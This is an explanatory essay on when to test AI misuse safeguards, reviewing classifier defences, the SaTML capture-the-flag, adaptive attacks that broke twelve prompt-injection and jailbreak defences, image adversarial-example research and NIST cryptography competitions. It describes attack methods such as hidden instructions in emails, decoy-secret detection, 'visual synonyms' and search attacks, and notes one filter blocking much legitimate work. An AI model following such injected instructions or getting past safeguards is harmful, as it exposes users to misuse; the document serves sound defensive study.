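# When to test an AI safety defence: before or after it is frozen

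## What freezing a defence means and why the order of moves matters

Developers of large AI models try to stop people from using these models to do harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes "misuse safeguards" as technical interventions that developers make for this purpose. "Defence" is slightly broader because it also covers measures such as closing a user's account.

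Developers expect their defences to have flaws, so they pay people to attack those defences, and outside researchers attack them too. There is less agreement about when to test. Testing can start while the developer can still change the defence, start only after she has frozen it, or continue for as long as the model is in use. The timing affects how useful a result is as evidence, because attackers and defenders respond to one another, and whoever moves last has an advantage.

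### The parts of a defence

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical defence of the kind they expect large AI companies to use. A user's request first reaches an input classifier, a separate model that only judges whether requests are harmful. If the request passes, it goes to the assistant, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it looks dangerous. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, then banned.

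*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers of this sort built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then produces example requests and answers of both kinds, which the developer uses to train the classifiers. While the assistant writes, the output classifier updates a score after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimating how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

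To freeze a defence is to fix its design, settings and model version so that nothing changes until a stated later date. In a system like this one a developer can freeze at least five things:

- The weights of the assistant, meaning the numbers that training produced and that determine its answers. A new version of the assistant may refuse different requests.
- The weights of the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer update these, and the assistant, every 24 hours with newly discovered attacks.
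- The thresholds. In a later version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set one so that the classifier refused 0.1% of exchanges in a standard collection of chatbot conversations. A stricter setting stops more attacks and more innocent users.
- The policy text. Editing the constitution has no effect on the classifiers until the developer generates new examples and retrains them, so the text can move while the classifiers stand still.
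- The account rules, such as how many suspicious requests lead to a ban and what proof of identity a new account needs.

The software that connects these parts belongs on the list as well. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have beaten the whole system. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error in the surrounding code, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Anyone who claims that a defence stayed frozen during a test therefore needs to list the parts that stayed fixed.

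### Freezing, publishing and releasing

People often confuse freezing a defence with publishing it (telling outsiders how it works) or releasing it (letting users reach the system it protects). Any of the three can happen without the others.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition, held at a conference on machine learning security, in which defences were frozen but not published. Teams hid a secret string in a language model's instructions and built a defence around it from three components: further instructions, a filter written in ordinary code, and a filter that was itself a language model. The organisers accepted 44 defences, which stayed fixed while other teams attacked them through a chat window or a programming interface, without seeing how they worked. The attackers extracted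 the secret from every defence at least once.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept changing its classifiers after publishing the method in January 2025, with certain details withheld for security. Further testing showed that the published design handled two families of attack badly: those that scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and those that have the assistant answer in disguised language. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that also monitors the answer as it is generated. An attacker who had studied only the 2025 paper would have prepared for an outdated design.

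Companies routinely release commercial software without publishing how it works. Google, for example, offers a filter called Model Armor whose workings are proprietary. Publishing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, also releases it and permanently freezes the defence inside the downloaded copies, because the maker cannot recall or repair them.

The distinction matters because freezing a defence gives an attacker a fixed target, publishing it gives him knowledge of it, and releasing it gives him access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect everything inside a model ("white-box") from those who see only its outputs and their numerical scores, and from those who see only the finished text. Testers sometimes get grey-box access, which is partial inside knowledge that ordinary users lack, such as the wording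 of a policy or the verdicts of a classifier.

According to *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (2024), the SaTML arrangement mirrors real security practice, in which defenders must prepare in advance and attackers adapt to what they find. That seems right for an open-weight model, but it is less true of a service that the developer hosts and patches every day.

### Red teams, jailbreaks and kinds of attack

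A red team attacks a defence so that its owner learns of its weaknesses. Its members may be employees, contractors or members of the public working for a reward, and increasingly they are programs. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained over many rounds to attack its other models, while training those models to resist it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its defences. A narrow jailbreak works for one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project, such as making a weapon, takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the model's answers needs reliable help with nearly every step.

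Testers differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Clymer and colleagues are stricter and require a mechanical recipe that turns any question into a prompt that the model answers as if it had no defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a graded scale instead. In its draft, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for a single action or target, and three if it enables at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little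 unless readers know which standard the testers used.

The attack success rate is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful tasks on which an attack works, and the two can differ widely. In the SaTML competition, attackers extracted a secret in about 4% of the 137,063 chats but broke every defence.

Much of the argument about when to test depends on the difference between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is written before the defence exists, or without regard to it, and testers replay it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that existing attacks were developed against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them merely because it is new. Withstanding static attacks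 is therefore necessary but far from sufficient to show that a defence is robust.

FAR.AI built its leaderboard test largely from old material, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques and running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It found working universal jailbreaks for roughly $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The failures are informative because anyone could have found them. The two clean results are harder to interpret, and FAR.AI calls the test a floor.

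*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after "a defense has been completely specified", which means after it is frozen. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. The paper compares this final attack to test data in machine learning, which researchers set aside until the end because examples can't be used to judge a model that has been adjusted to fit them. In practice, an attacker can also test a defence that is still changing, but the results then apply only to the version attacked.

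A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues work through an example for the defence above.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long held that a tester should assume "the enemy knows the system", as the American mathematician Claude Shannon put it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

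A widely used design leaks through bribery, captured equipment or study of the product. Replacing a whole design is slow and expensive, whereas a new key costs almost nothing. Designers should therefore keep secret only what they can replace cheaply, and judge the system as if everything else were public.

Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each, apply this principle to AI. They assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of whoever attacked it. The SaTML competition suggests that this assumption is not too harsh. Attackers there could not read the defences, but many correctly guessed that other teams had built defences similar to their own. Several defences planted false secrets as decoys. The successful attackers noticed that the same strings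 kept appearing, concluded that they were fakes and told the model to ignore them.

The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, because an AI defence has no obvious key. The classifier's weights are the closest equivalent, but replacing them takes a training run, and the new classifier may fail on some of the same inputs as the old one. Developers keep some details secret, as Anthropic did, and this probably slows some attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this as long as the claim of safety doesn't depend on those details staying secret.

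### The advantage of moving second

Suppose a defender can choose between two defences, D1 and D2, and an attacker between two attacks, A1 and A2. The table gives the attack success rate for each pairing, as a share of attempts.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence D1 | 10% | 80% |
| Defence D2 | 70% | 20% |

Suppose the attacker commits first. If he chooses A1, the defender answers with D1 and he succeeds 10% of the time. If he chooses A2, she answers with D2 and he succeeds 20% of the time, so the best he can secure is 20%. Now suppose the defender commits first. If she chooses D1, he answers with A2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If she chooses D2, he answers with A1 and succeeds 70% of the time, so the lowest she can hold him to is 70%. The defences and attacks are the same in both cases, so the rise from 20% to 70% is due entirely to the order of moves.

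The table also shows how a static test can mislead. If the developer tests only against A1, an old, well-known attack, she finds that it succeeds 10% of the time against D1 and 70% against D2, so she ships D1. The attacker then switches to A2, which succeeds against D1 80% of the time, a higher rate than any attack in the table achieves against D2.

The general rule is the minimax inequality. Write $r(d,a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. The defender wants it low and the attacker wants it high, and for any set of defences and attacks

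$$\max_a \min_d r(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a r(d,a).$$

On the left of the inequality, the attacker picks $a$ first and the defender replies with her best $d$. On the right, she picks first and he replies. The University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems* gives the proof in three steps. Against any attack $a$, the defender's best reply does at least as well as any particular defence $d'$, so $\min_d r(d,a) \le r(d',a)$. This holds for every attack, so we can take the maximum of each side over $a$, which gives $\max_a \min_d r(d,a) \le \max_a r(d',a)$. This in turn holds for every $d'$, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, so $\max_a \min_d r(d,a) \le \min_d \max_a r(d,a)$.

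The two sides can be equal, and then the order makes no difference. Randomising is one way to make them equal. If the defender chooses at random for each request, with a 5 in 12 chance of using D1 and a 7 in 12 chance of using D2, either attack succeeds 45% of the time, and knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who has to commit first can secure the same 45% by tossing a coin to choose between A1 and A2. Randomising protects the defender only if the attacker doesn't know which defence he faces when he attacks. A developer who freezes a single version and leaves it in place gives up this protection.

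In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) alternately attacked and retrained a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and the advantage shifted between attacker and defender. The network misread 2.6% of ordinary images. In one series, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised the error rate to 98.3%. Retraining the network on the altered images cut the error rate under the same attack to 1.5%. A new attack, computed against the retrained network, raised it to 89.2%. A second retraining cut errors under the new attack to 1.7%, but the first attack now worked again, with an error rate of 84.1%. After 80 rounds, the network held up well against a fresh attack of the same kind (4.3% errors) but still misread 35.2% of images from the first attack.

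Hamm and Mehra then trained a network to withstand the attacker's best reply, which is the case on the right-hand side of the inequality. Its worst error rate against the same family of attacks was 14.4%. It failed every time against a different kind of attack, in which a second neural network learns to alter the images. These systems are tiny by present standards, and the percentages can't be applied to a chatbot. But the last result points to a limit of the whole approach, which is that a defender can prepare only for the attacks in her table.

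In game theory, the version in which the defender commits and the attacker observes is called a sequential defend-attack game, or Stackelberg game. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) makes a related criticism of the standard solutions: they assume that the defender knows the attacker's aims and beliefs, which she usually does not. A developer about to release a defence does not have the full table either. She knows a few columns and hires a red team to find others before somebody else does.

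### Three answers to the timing question

The inequality shows who benefits from moving last, but not when a developer should test. People give three answers, and a developer can follow more than one. The answers differ mainly in which test result a developer should rely on to decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

Some would test after the freeze and let well-informed attackers work on the exact version that users will get, since real attackers will target that version. The case for this is stronger if tailoring an attack to one defence makes it much more effective, and if small changes to a defence make earlier results unreliable. It is strongest when the defence won't change after release, as in an open-weight model.

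Others would test before release, while the developer can still fix what the red team finds or delay the launch. OpenAI describes a similar process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It says it evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, requires a safety review before the next, and has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. This is the company's own account, though outsiders can at least observe a postponed launch. The case for early testing is strong if a single failure after launch could do irreversible harm and if weaknesses in an unfinished version tend to remain in the finished one. It is weaker if late changes to the defence create weaknesses that the red team had no chance to find.

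The remaining answer is to keep testing and repairing while the system is in use, because the numbers of attackers and known attack methods both grow after release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have backed public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, partly to keep defences effective after deployment. They also warned that sorting through the reports could take considerable work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. This answer looks best if attackers keep finding new weaknesses long after any test of reasonable length would have ended, and if the developer learns of a break and fixes it before many people can use it. It offers little to the maker of an open-weight model, who cannot repair copies that other people hold.

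## The case for testing a defence after it has been fixed

Much of the case for testing after the freeze comes from researchers who regularly break published defences, including Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Milad Nasr. They argue that a real attacker studies the finished defence and keeps changing his method until something works, so a test measures robustness only if the tester does the same. Such a test has to wait until the defence is frozen, because its result applies only to the version attacked.

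Breaking a defence tells a developer more than failing to break it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack shows a defence can fail, while the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. No experiment can show that. Nasr and colleagues think testers can at most try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail, so the strength of a clean result depends on how hard they tried.

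### The record in image recognition

The evidence first came from programs that recognise images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network misclassify it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The designers of each defence claimed it could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences worked by spoiling the gradient, which attackers usually use to find pictures that fool the network. Some did this on purpose and others by accident. The pictures still existed, and Athalye and colleagues built tools that could find them. They broke six of the seven defences completely and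 the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each team of designers had set on the attacker.

One of these defences randomly resized and padded each picture before the network saw it. Its designers had dismissed an attack that allowed for many different resizings as computationally impossible. The network classified 32.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings, and accuracy fell to zero. The two defences that didn't rely on spoiled gradients both trained the network on altered pictures. They performed roughly as well as their designers had said, though their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%.

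*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks on them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such tests, and got past every one. They sent their results to the designers before publishing. Twelve teams confirmed them and the thirteenth didn't reply.

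Some designers had borrowed an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others had tailored an attack but aimed it badly. One defence combined a network that named the object in a picture with a detector for each kind of object, which rejected suspicious pictures. Tramèr and colleagues thought that its designers "seemed to have done everything right" and expected it to hold. But the designers' own attack had targeted all the detectors, when an attacker needs to fool only the one for the object that the network has wrongly named. An attack aimed at that detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

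Tramèr and colleagues argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, which they called an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. Surviving even an adaptive attack is therefore only a sanity check if the attack was designed for another defence. They also insisted that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. The best automated tool of the time had only partly succeeded against two defences that the researchers' own attacks broke completely.

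Image recognition models still have no good defence against pictures altered to fool them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the defences that have withstood adaptive attacks and finds serious limits in all of them. For instance, training on altered pictures works poorly for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration left out of the training.

### Attacks on twelve language-model defences

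Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in October 2025 that people who defend language models had forgotten this history. Most tested a new defence by replaying a fixed set of known attack prompts, or by running a generic attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the way image researchers had tested defences a decade earlier.

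They chose twelve defences of four types. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most targeted prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads for a user, such as an email or a calendar entry.

- Three add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to block jailbreaks.
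- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four put a separate classifier around the model: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises the alarm if the assistant takes the same actions anyway.

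They tested these defences against four kinds of attacker: gradient, reinforcement-learning, search and human. All four follow the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the best attempts. The gradient attacker uses the model's internal numbers to calculate promising changes to the attack. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained further with rewards for success. It had 32 sessions of five tries on each task, and could read the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. The search attacker used one model to rewrite the most promising attempts and another to grade them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.

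The attackers also needed different levels of access, from white-box access to only the model's finished text. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attacker only against RPO. Although this kind of attacker needs the most access, they trusted it least, because small changes of wording can affect a language model in large and unpredictable ways. When the search attacker faced a classifier, it received the classifier's confidence score and verdict after each attempt, information that the operator of a live service need not reveal.

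The table compares a static attack with the search attack for seven of the defences, each protecting two models. The static attack is the standard one supplied with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI assistants. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
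|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static column for GPT-5 Mini is the paper's clearest argument against static tests. The old attack fails against every defence, but it also fails against the undefended model. A designer who tested a defence on that model with this attack would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

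The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attack, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. It also got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tried. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Nasr and colleagues tried both models with each of the seven defences in the table, and the retraining usually added little protection. The largest gain was with MELON, where the search attack's success rate fell from 95% with ordinary Llama to 84% with MetaSecAlign. With PIGuard, the attack did slightly better against the retrained model, at 64% compared with 61%.

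PIGuard looks like the best of the filters partly because it also blocked legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard.

A fixed defence lets an attacker study its design and keep trying against it, and the results for MELON help to separate these two advantages. With Llama as the protected model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. With the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time, by finding instructions that produced harmless behaviour during the second run. Knowing the design clearly helped, but most of the attack's success came from repeated attempts with feedback. This is only one defence on one model, but if it is typical, letting testers attack the real system matters more than giving them the documentation.

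Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote hidden instructions and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it dealt with them. The organisers didn't tell them which model they faced, or that it might have a defence. The organisers reported that each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

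On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, people collectively succeeded on all of them and the program on 69%. That comparison isn't quite fair, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The program came close to the best individual with little tuning for each defence, which suggests that Tramèr and colleagues' warning about automated attacks applies somewhat less than it used to. A developer can now run a fairly strong adaptive test with little effort, although it will miss attacks that a crowd would find.

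The twelve defences weren't a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues left out one promising family on purpose. "Plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL have the assistant decide on its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. The attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read a message before it can know what to do. The paper therefore shows that twelve fairly well-known defences fell to an adaptive attacker after the usual tests had revealed little of their weakness, but not that every defence would.

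### How cryptographers do it

Testing fixed designs is an established practice in cryptography. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs for ciphers and digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) records that NIST received 82 entries by the November 2017 deadline, accepted 69 and posted their full specifications online for anyone to attack. NIST cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, and chose its first four winners in July 2022.

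NIST didn't freeze the designs for the whole of that time. Before the third round, for example, teams could make minor changes and resubmit, and NIST published the new versions for another round of attack. During the second round, researchers broke one of the parameter sets of an entry called HQC. These sets are the numbers that determine how strong a particular version of the cipher is. The team dropped the broken set and kept others that avoided the attack. NIST selected HQC for standardisation in March 2025 (NIST, *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, 2025).

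Another entry, SIKE, ended differently. It built on SIDH, a method for agreeing secret keys that dates from 2011 according to conference slides by Castryck and Decru (2023). On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. Alagic and colleagues called it promising but said it needed further study because it was relatively new. They also noted a possible weak point. In SIDH the two parties exchange extra information about points on a curve, and researchers had used this to weaken variants of the method, though not SIKE itself.

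Before the end of the month, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* described a program that used the extra information to recover a secret key from the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, reported the attack on the competition's public forum on 30 July. Two days later, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the larger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Rainbow, a signature scheme and one of the seven finalists in the third round, had also been broken a few months earlier, according to Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE*.

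The SIKE case supports both sides of the timing argument. The method behind SIKE had been public for eleven years, and NIST's reviewers had examined SIKE itself through three rounds, so surviving a long test does not prove that a design is safe. But the process caught the flaw before NIST made SIKE a standard. Because the relevant part of the design had not changed, researchers could build on one another's partial attacks until one broke it completely. If the designers had changed that part every few months, much of the earlier work might have been wasted.

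AI developers can't copy the whole procedure because it takes years, and a company that replaces its model every few months would withdraw the version under test long before testing finished. NIST took more than five years to pick its first winners. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* reports that nine further signature schemes moved into a new round after 18 months of evaluation, again with a chance to update their specifications. That round should last about two years, according to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*.

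Cryptographers also know exactly what counts as a break, because NIST gave entrants formal definitions of security. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another model. Nasr and colleagues found that attack programs sometimes learned to fool this judge instead of the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. The competition's length is harder to copy than its cycle, in which developers freeze a version, publish it or at least open it to outsiders, collect the attacks, then revise the version and freeze it again.

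### Whether a defence can fail and what it costs to break

One objection is that a successful attack with an unlimited budget shows only that a defence can be broken. A developer also wants to know how hard the defence is to break, since most real attackers have limited money, skill and patience. A defence that takes an expert a week to break can still be useful.

Nasr and colleagues concede that they set out to learn whether defences worked, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". They defend this choice by distinguishing attacks that are infeasible from those that are merely inconvenient. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for a day isn't secure in that sense, and they don't think it deserves the name. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point on a smaller scale,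 arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

This argument is persuasive for ciphers, whose designers can make an attack require more resources than anyone has. It is less helpful to an AI developer, who still has to choose a defence even though every one in the paper fails the cryptographer's standard. A tenfold difference in the resources an attack requires might matter a good deal to that choice, particularly if the attacker is an amateur.

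The paper does contain some evidence of how much work a defence adds for an attacker, though it didn't set out to measure this. It reports how many queries the search attack needed before its first success. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median was 13. PIGuard raised it to 46, the largest proportional increase from any defence on any of the four models. Most of the other defences less than doubled the median. The medians leave out scenarios where the attack never succeeded, so they understate the protection somewhat. Even so, these defences seem to have added minutes of computer time to an attack, when a developer might have hoped for weeks of work.

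The competition results are more mixed. On one challenge, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts instead of nine. Against GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. PromptGuard appeared to make attacks easier, since the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to do that, so the difference probably reflects who attempted which challenge and how much practice they had. This makes rates per submission from an open competition a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

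The number of attempts an attack needs matters more on a service that monitors its users. The search attack could try 800 times without consequences, whereas the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues would suspend and then ban a user who kept sending suspicious requests. None of the twelve defences included such measures. A defence that triples the number of attempts needed may be worth having against a jailbreaker who has to open a new account every few attempts. It is worth less against prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on his own assistant before sending anything to the victim.

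The objection is a fair criticism of what these researchers measured, but not of testing a finished defence. Testers can record the hours they spend, and the defence has to stay the same for an estimate of effort just as much as for a verdict. If it changes halfway through, the total hours don't measure the effort needed to break either version.

### Finding faults late

The other main objection is that if the most demanding test comes after the freeze, it will find faults when they take the most work to fix. The developer has to reopen the design, perhaps retrain a model, and then test again, because the earlier result no longer applies. With a launch date approaching, she may be tempted to explain the faults away.

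Academic researchers don't feel this pressure much. Tramèr and colleagues believed that no working system relied on any of the thirteen defences they broke, so the designers lost little beyond a claim in a paper. For a company, the consequences depend on the fault. Moving a classifier's threshold is quick, though it may block more innocent users. But many of the faults in these papers were in the basic idea, so changing a setting would not have helped.

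A good example is thermometer encoding, a defence that converted the colours in a picture into strings of ones and zeros. Its designers wanted to break up networks' roughly linear response to small changes, but Athalye and colleagues found that it mainly spoiled the gradient that attacks use. Combined with training on altered pictures, the encoding seemed to give 80% accuracy under attack. An attack by Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, which is lower than the roughly 50% that the same sort of training gives without the encoding.

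Athalye and colleagues noticed that, in the designers' own results, attacks borrowed from a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the attack the designers had built with full knowledge of their system. An attacker who knows less shouldn't do better, and when one does, the better-informed attack is probably faulty. The designers could have caught the problem themselves before they published.

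Nasr and colleagues would answer the objection in roughly this way. They advise designers to try to break a new defence themselves, since the person who built it is often best placed to see its weaknesses, and then to make it easy for outsiders to attack. This early testing should find the easy faults, so that the test of the finished version finds only what is left. Another answer is to plan for repairs, as NIST did in its competition. A team that learned of a flaw during one round had a chance to fix it before the next.

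However, early attacks by the designer can't replace the later test. Nearly all the designers in Tramèr and colleagues' study had attacked their own defences with adaptive methods, and all of them had missed something. They knew their systems well, but they had reasons to stop looking once their results were good. An outsider with a fixed target and no stake in the result is likely to look harder.

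Testing after the freeze can still happen before release. A developer can freeze a version, let outsiders attack it for some weeks and release it only if she is satisfied with what they find. For an open-weight model, this is the last chance to fix any weaknesses they discover. For a hosted service, the delay may be harder to justify, because the developer will probably change the defence again soon after launch and the test results will start to become outdated.

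## The case for testing before release, while the defence can still be changed

Developers who host their own models do much of their testing in a limited period before launch. A fault that a tester finds in this period has harmed nobody, and the developer can still fix it or postpone the launch. If an attacker finds it a week after launch, the developer has to fix it while the attacker is using it.

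OpenAI has brought in outsiders to look for such faults since 2022, when it was preparing DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", which are, roughly, harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

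Governments test models before release too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. By the end of that year it had published assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, jointly with its American counterpart, of OpenAI's o1. A government can also step in after launch, but by then customers may have started to rely on the model. The United States stepped in this way in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

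### A red-teaming schedule

Ahmad and colleagues divide a red-teaming campaign into four steps. The developer picks testers suited to the risks that worry her, decides which version of the system they will attack, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their reports into repeatable tests. The version she chooses largely determines how she can use the findings. The paper compares three kinds of pre-launch version with the released product, and the comparison suggests a schedule for testing.

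The earliest version worth testing is a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model before the developer has added any defences. Testers use it to learn what an attacker might get from the model if every defence failed. The developer can still change almost anything at this point, including the rest of the training and the plan for the classifiers. But a raw checkpoint is awkward to use and less helpful than the finished model, so testing it may understate what the finished model can do. Some findings will also be out of date by launch because the system will have changed.

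A near-final model has learned to refuse harmful requests but doesn't yet have all its outer defences. Testers can measure how well the refusals hold, and the developer can still retrain the model or design classifiers to catch what it misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied three models released that July, includes results for the models' refusals on their own. On the most dangerous biology prompts, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On harmless biology prompts, it avoided an unnecessary refusal 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. It is easier to accept slightly weaker refusals in exchange for far fewer unnecessary ones when separate classifiers check the answers.

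A release candidate is the complete system, more or less as the developer means to ship it. Testers can attack the refusals and the classifiers together, which could reveal a gap between them. The developer can still move a threshold, retrain a classifier or rewrite the policy. Retraining the assistant itself is a bigger step, because it takes longer and makes the earlier results less relevant. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a release candidate may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the real service. Only a test after launch covers everything, and by then people are already using the system.

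A release candidate also has no ordinary users. OpenAI tries to compensate by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, then counting the replies that break OpenAI's rules. Using this method, it predicted, for example, that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI used the same method to reproduce GPT-5.5's real record, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. This is a good way to anticipate accidents, but it is little help in anticipating attacks, because attackers would adapt to the new model.

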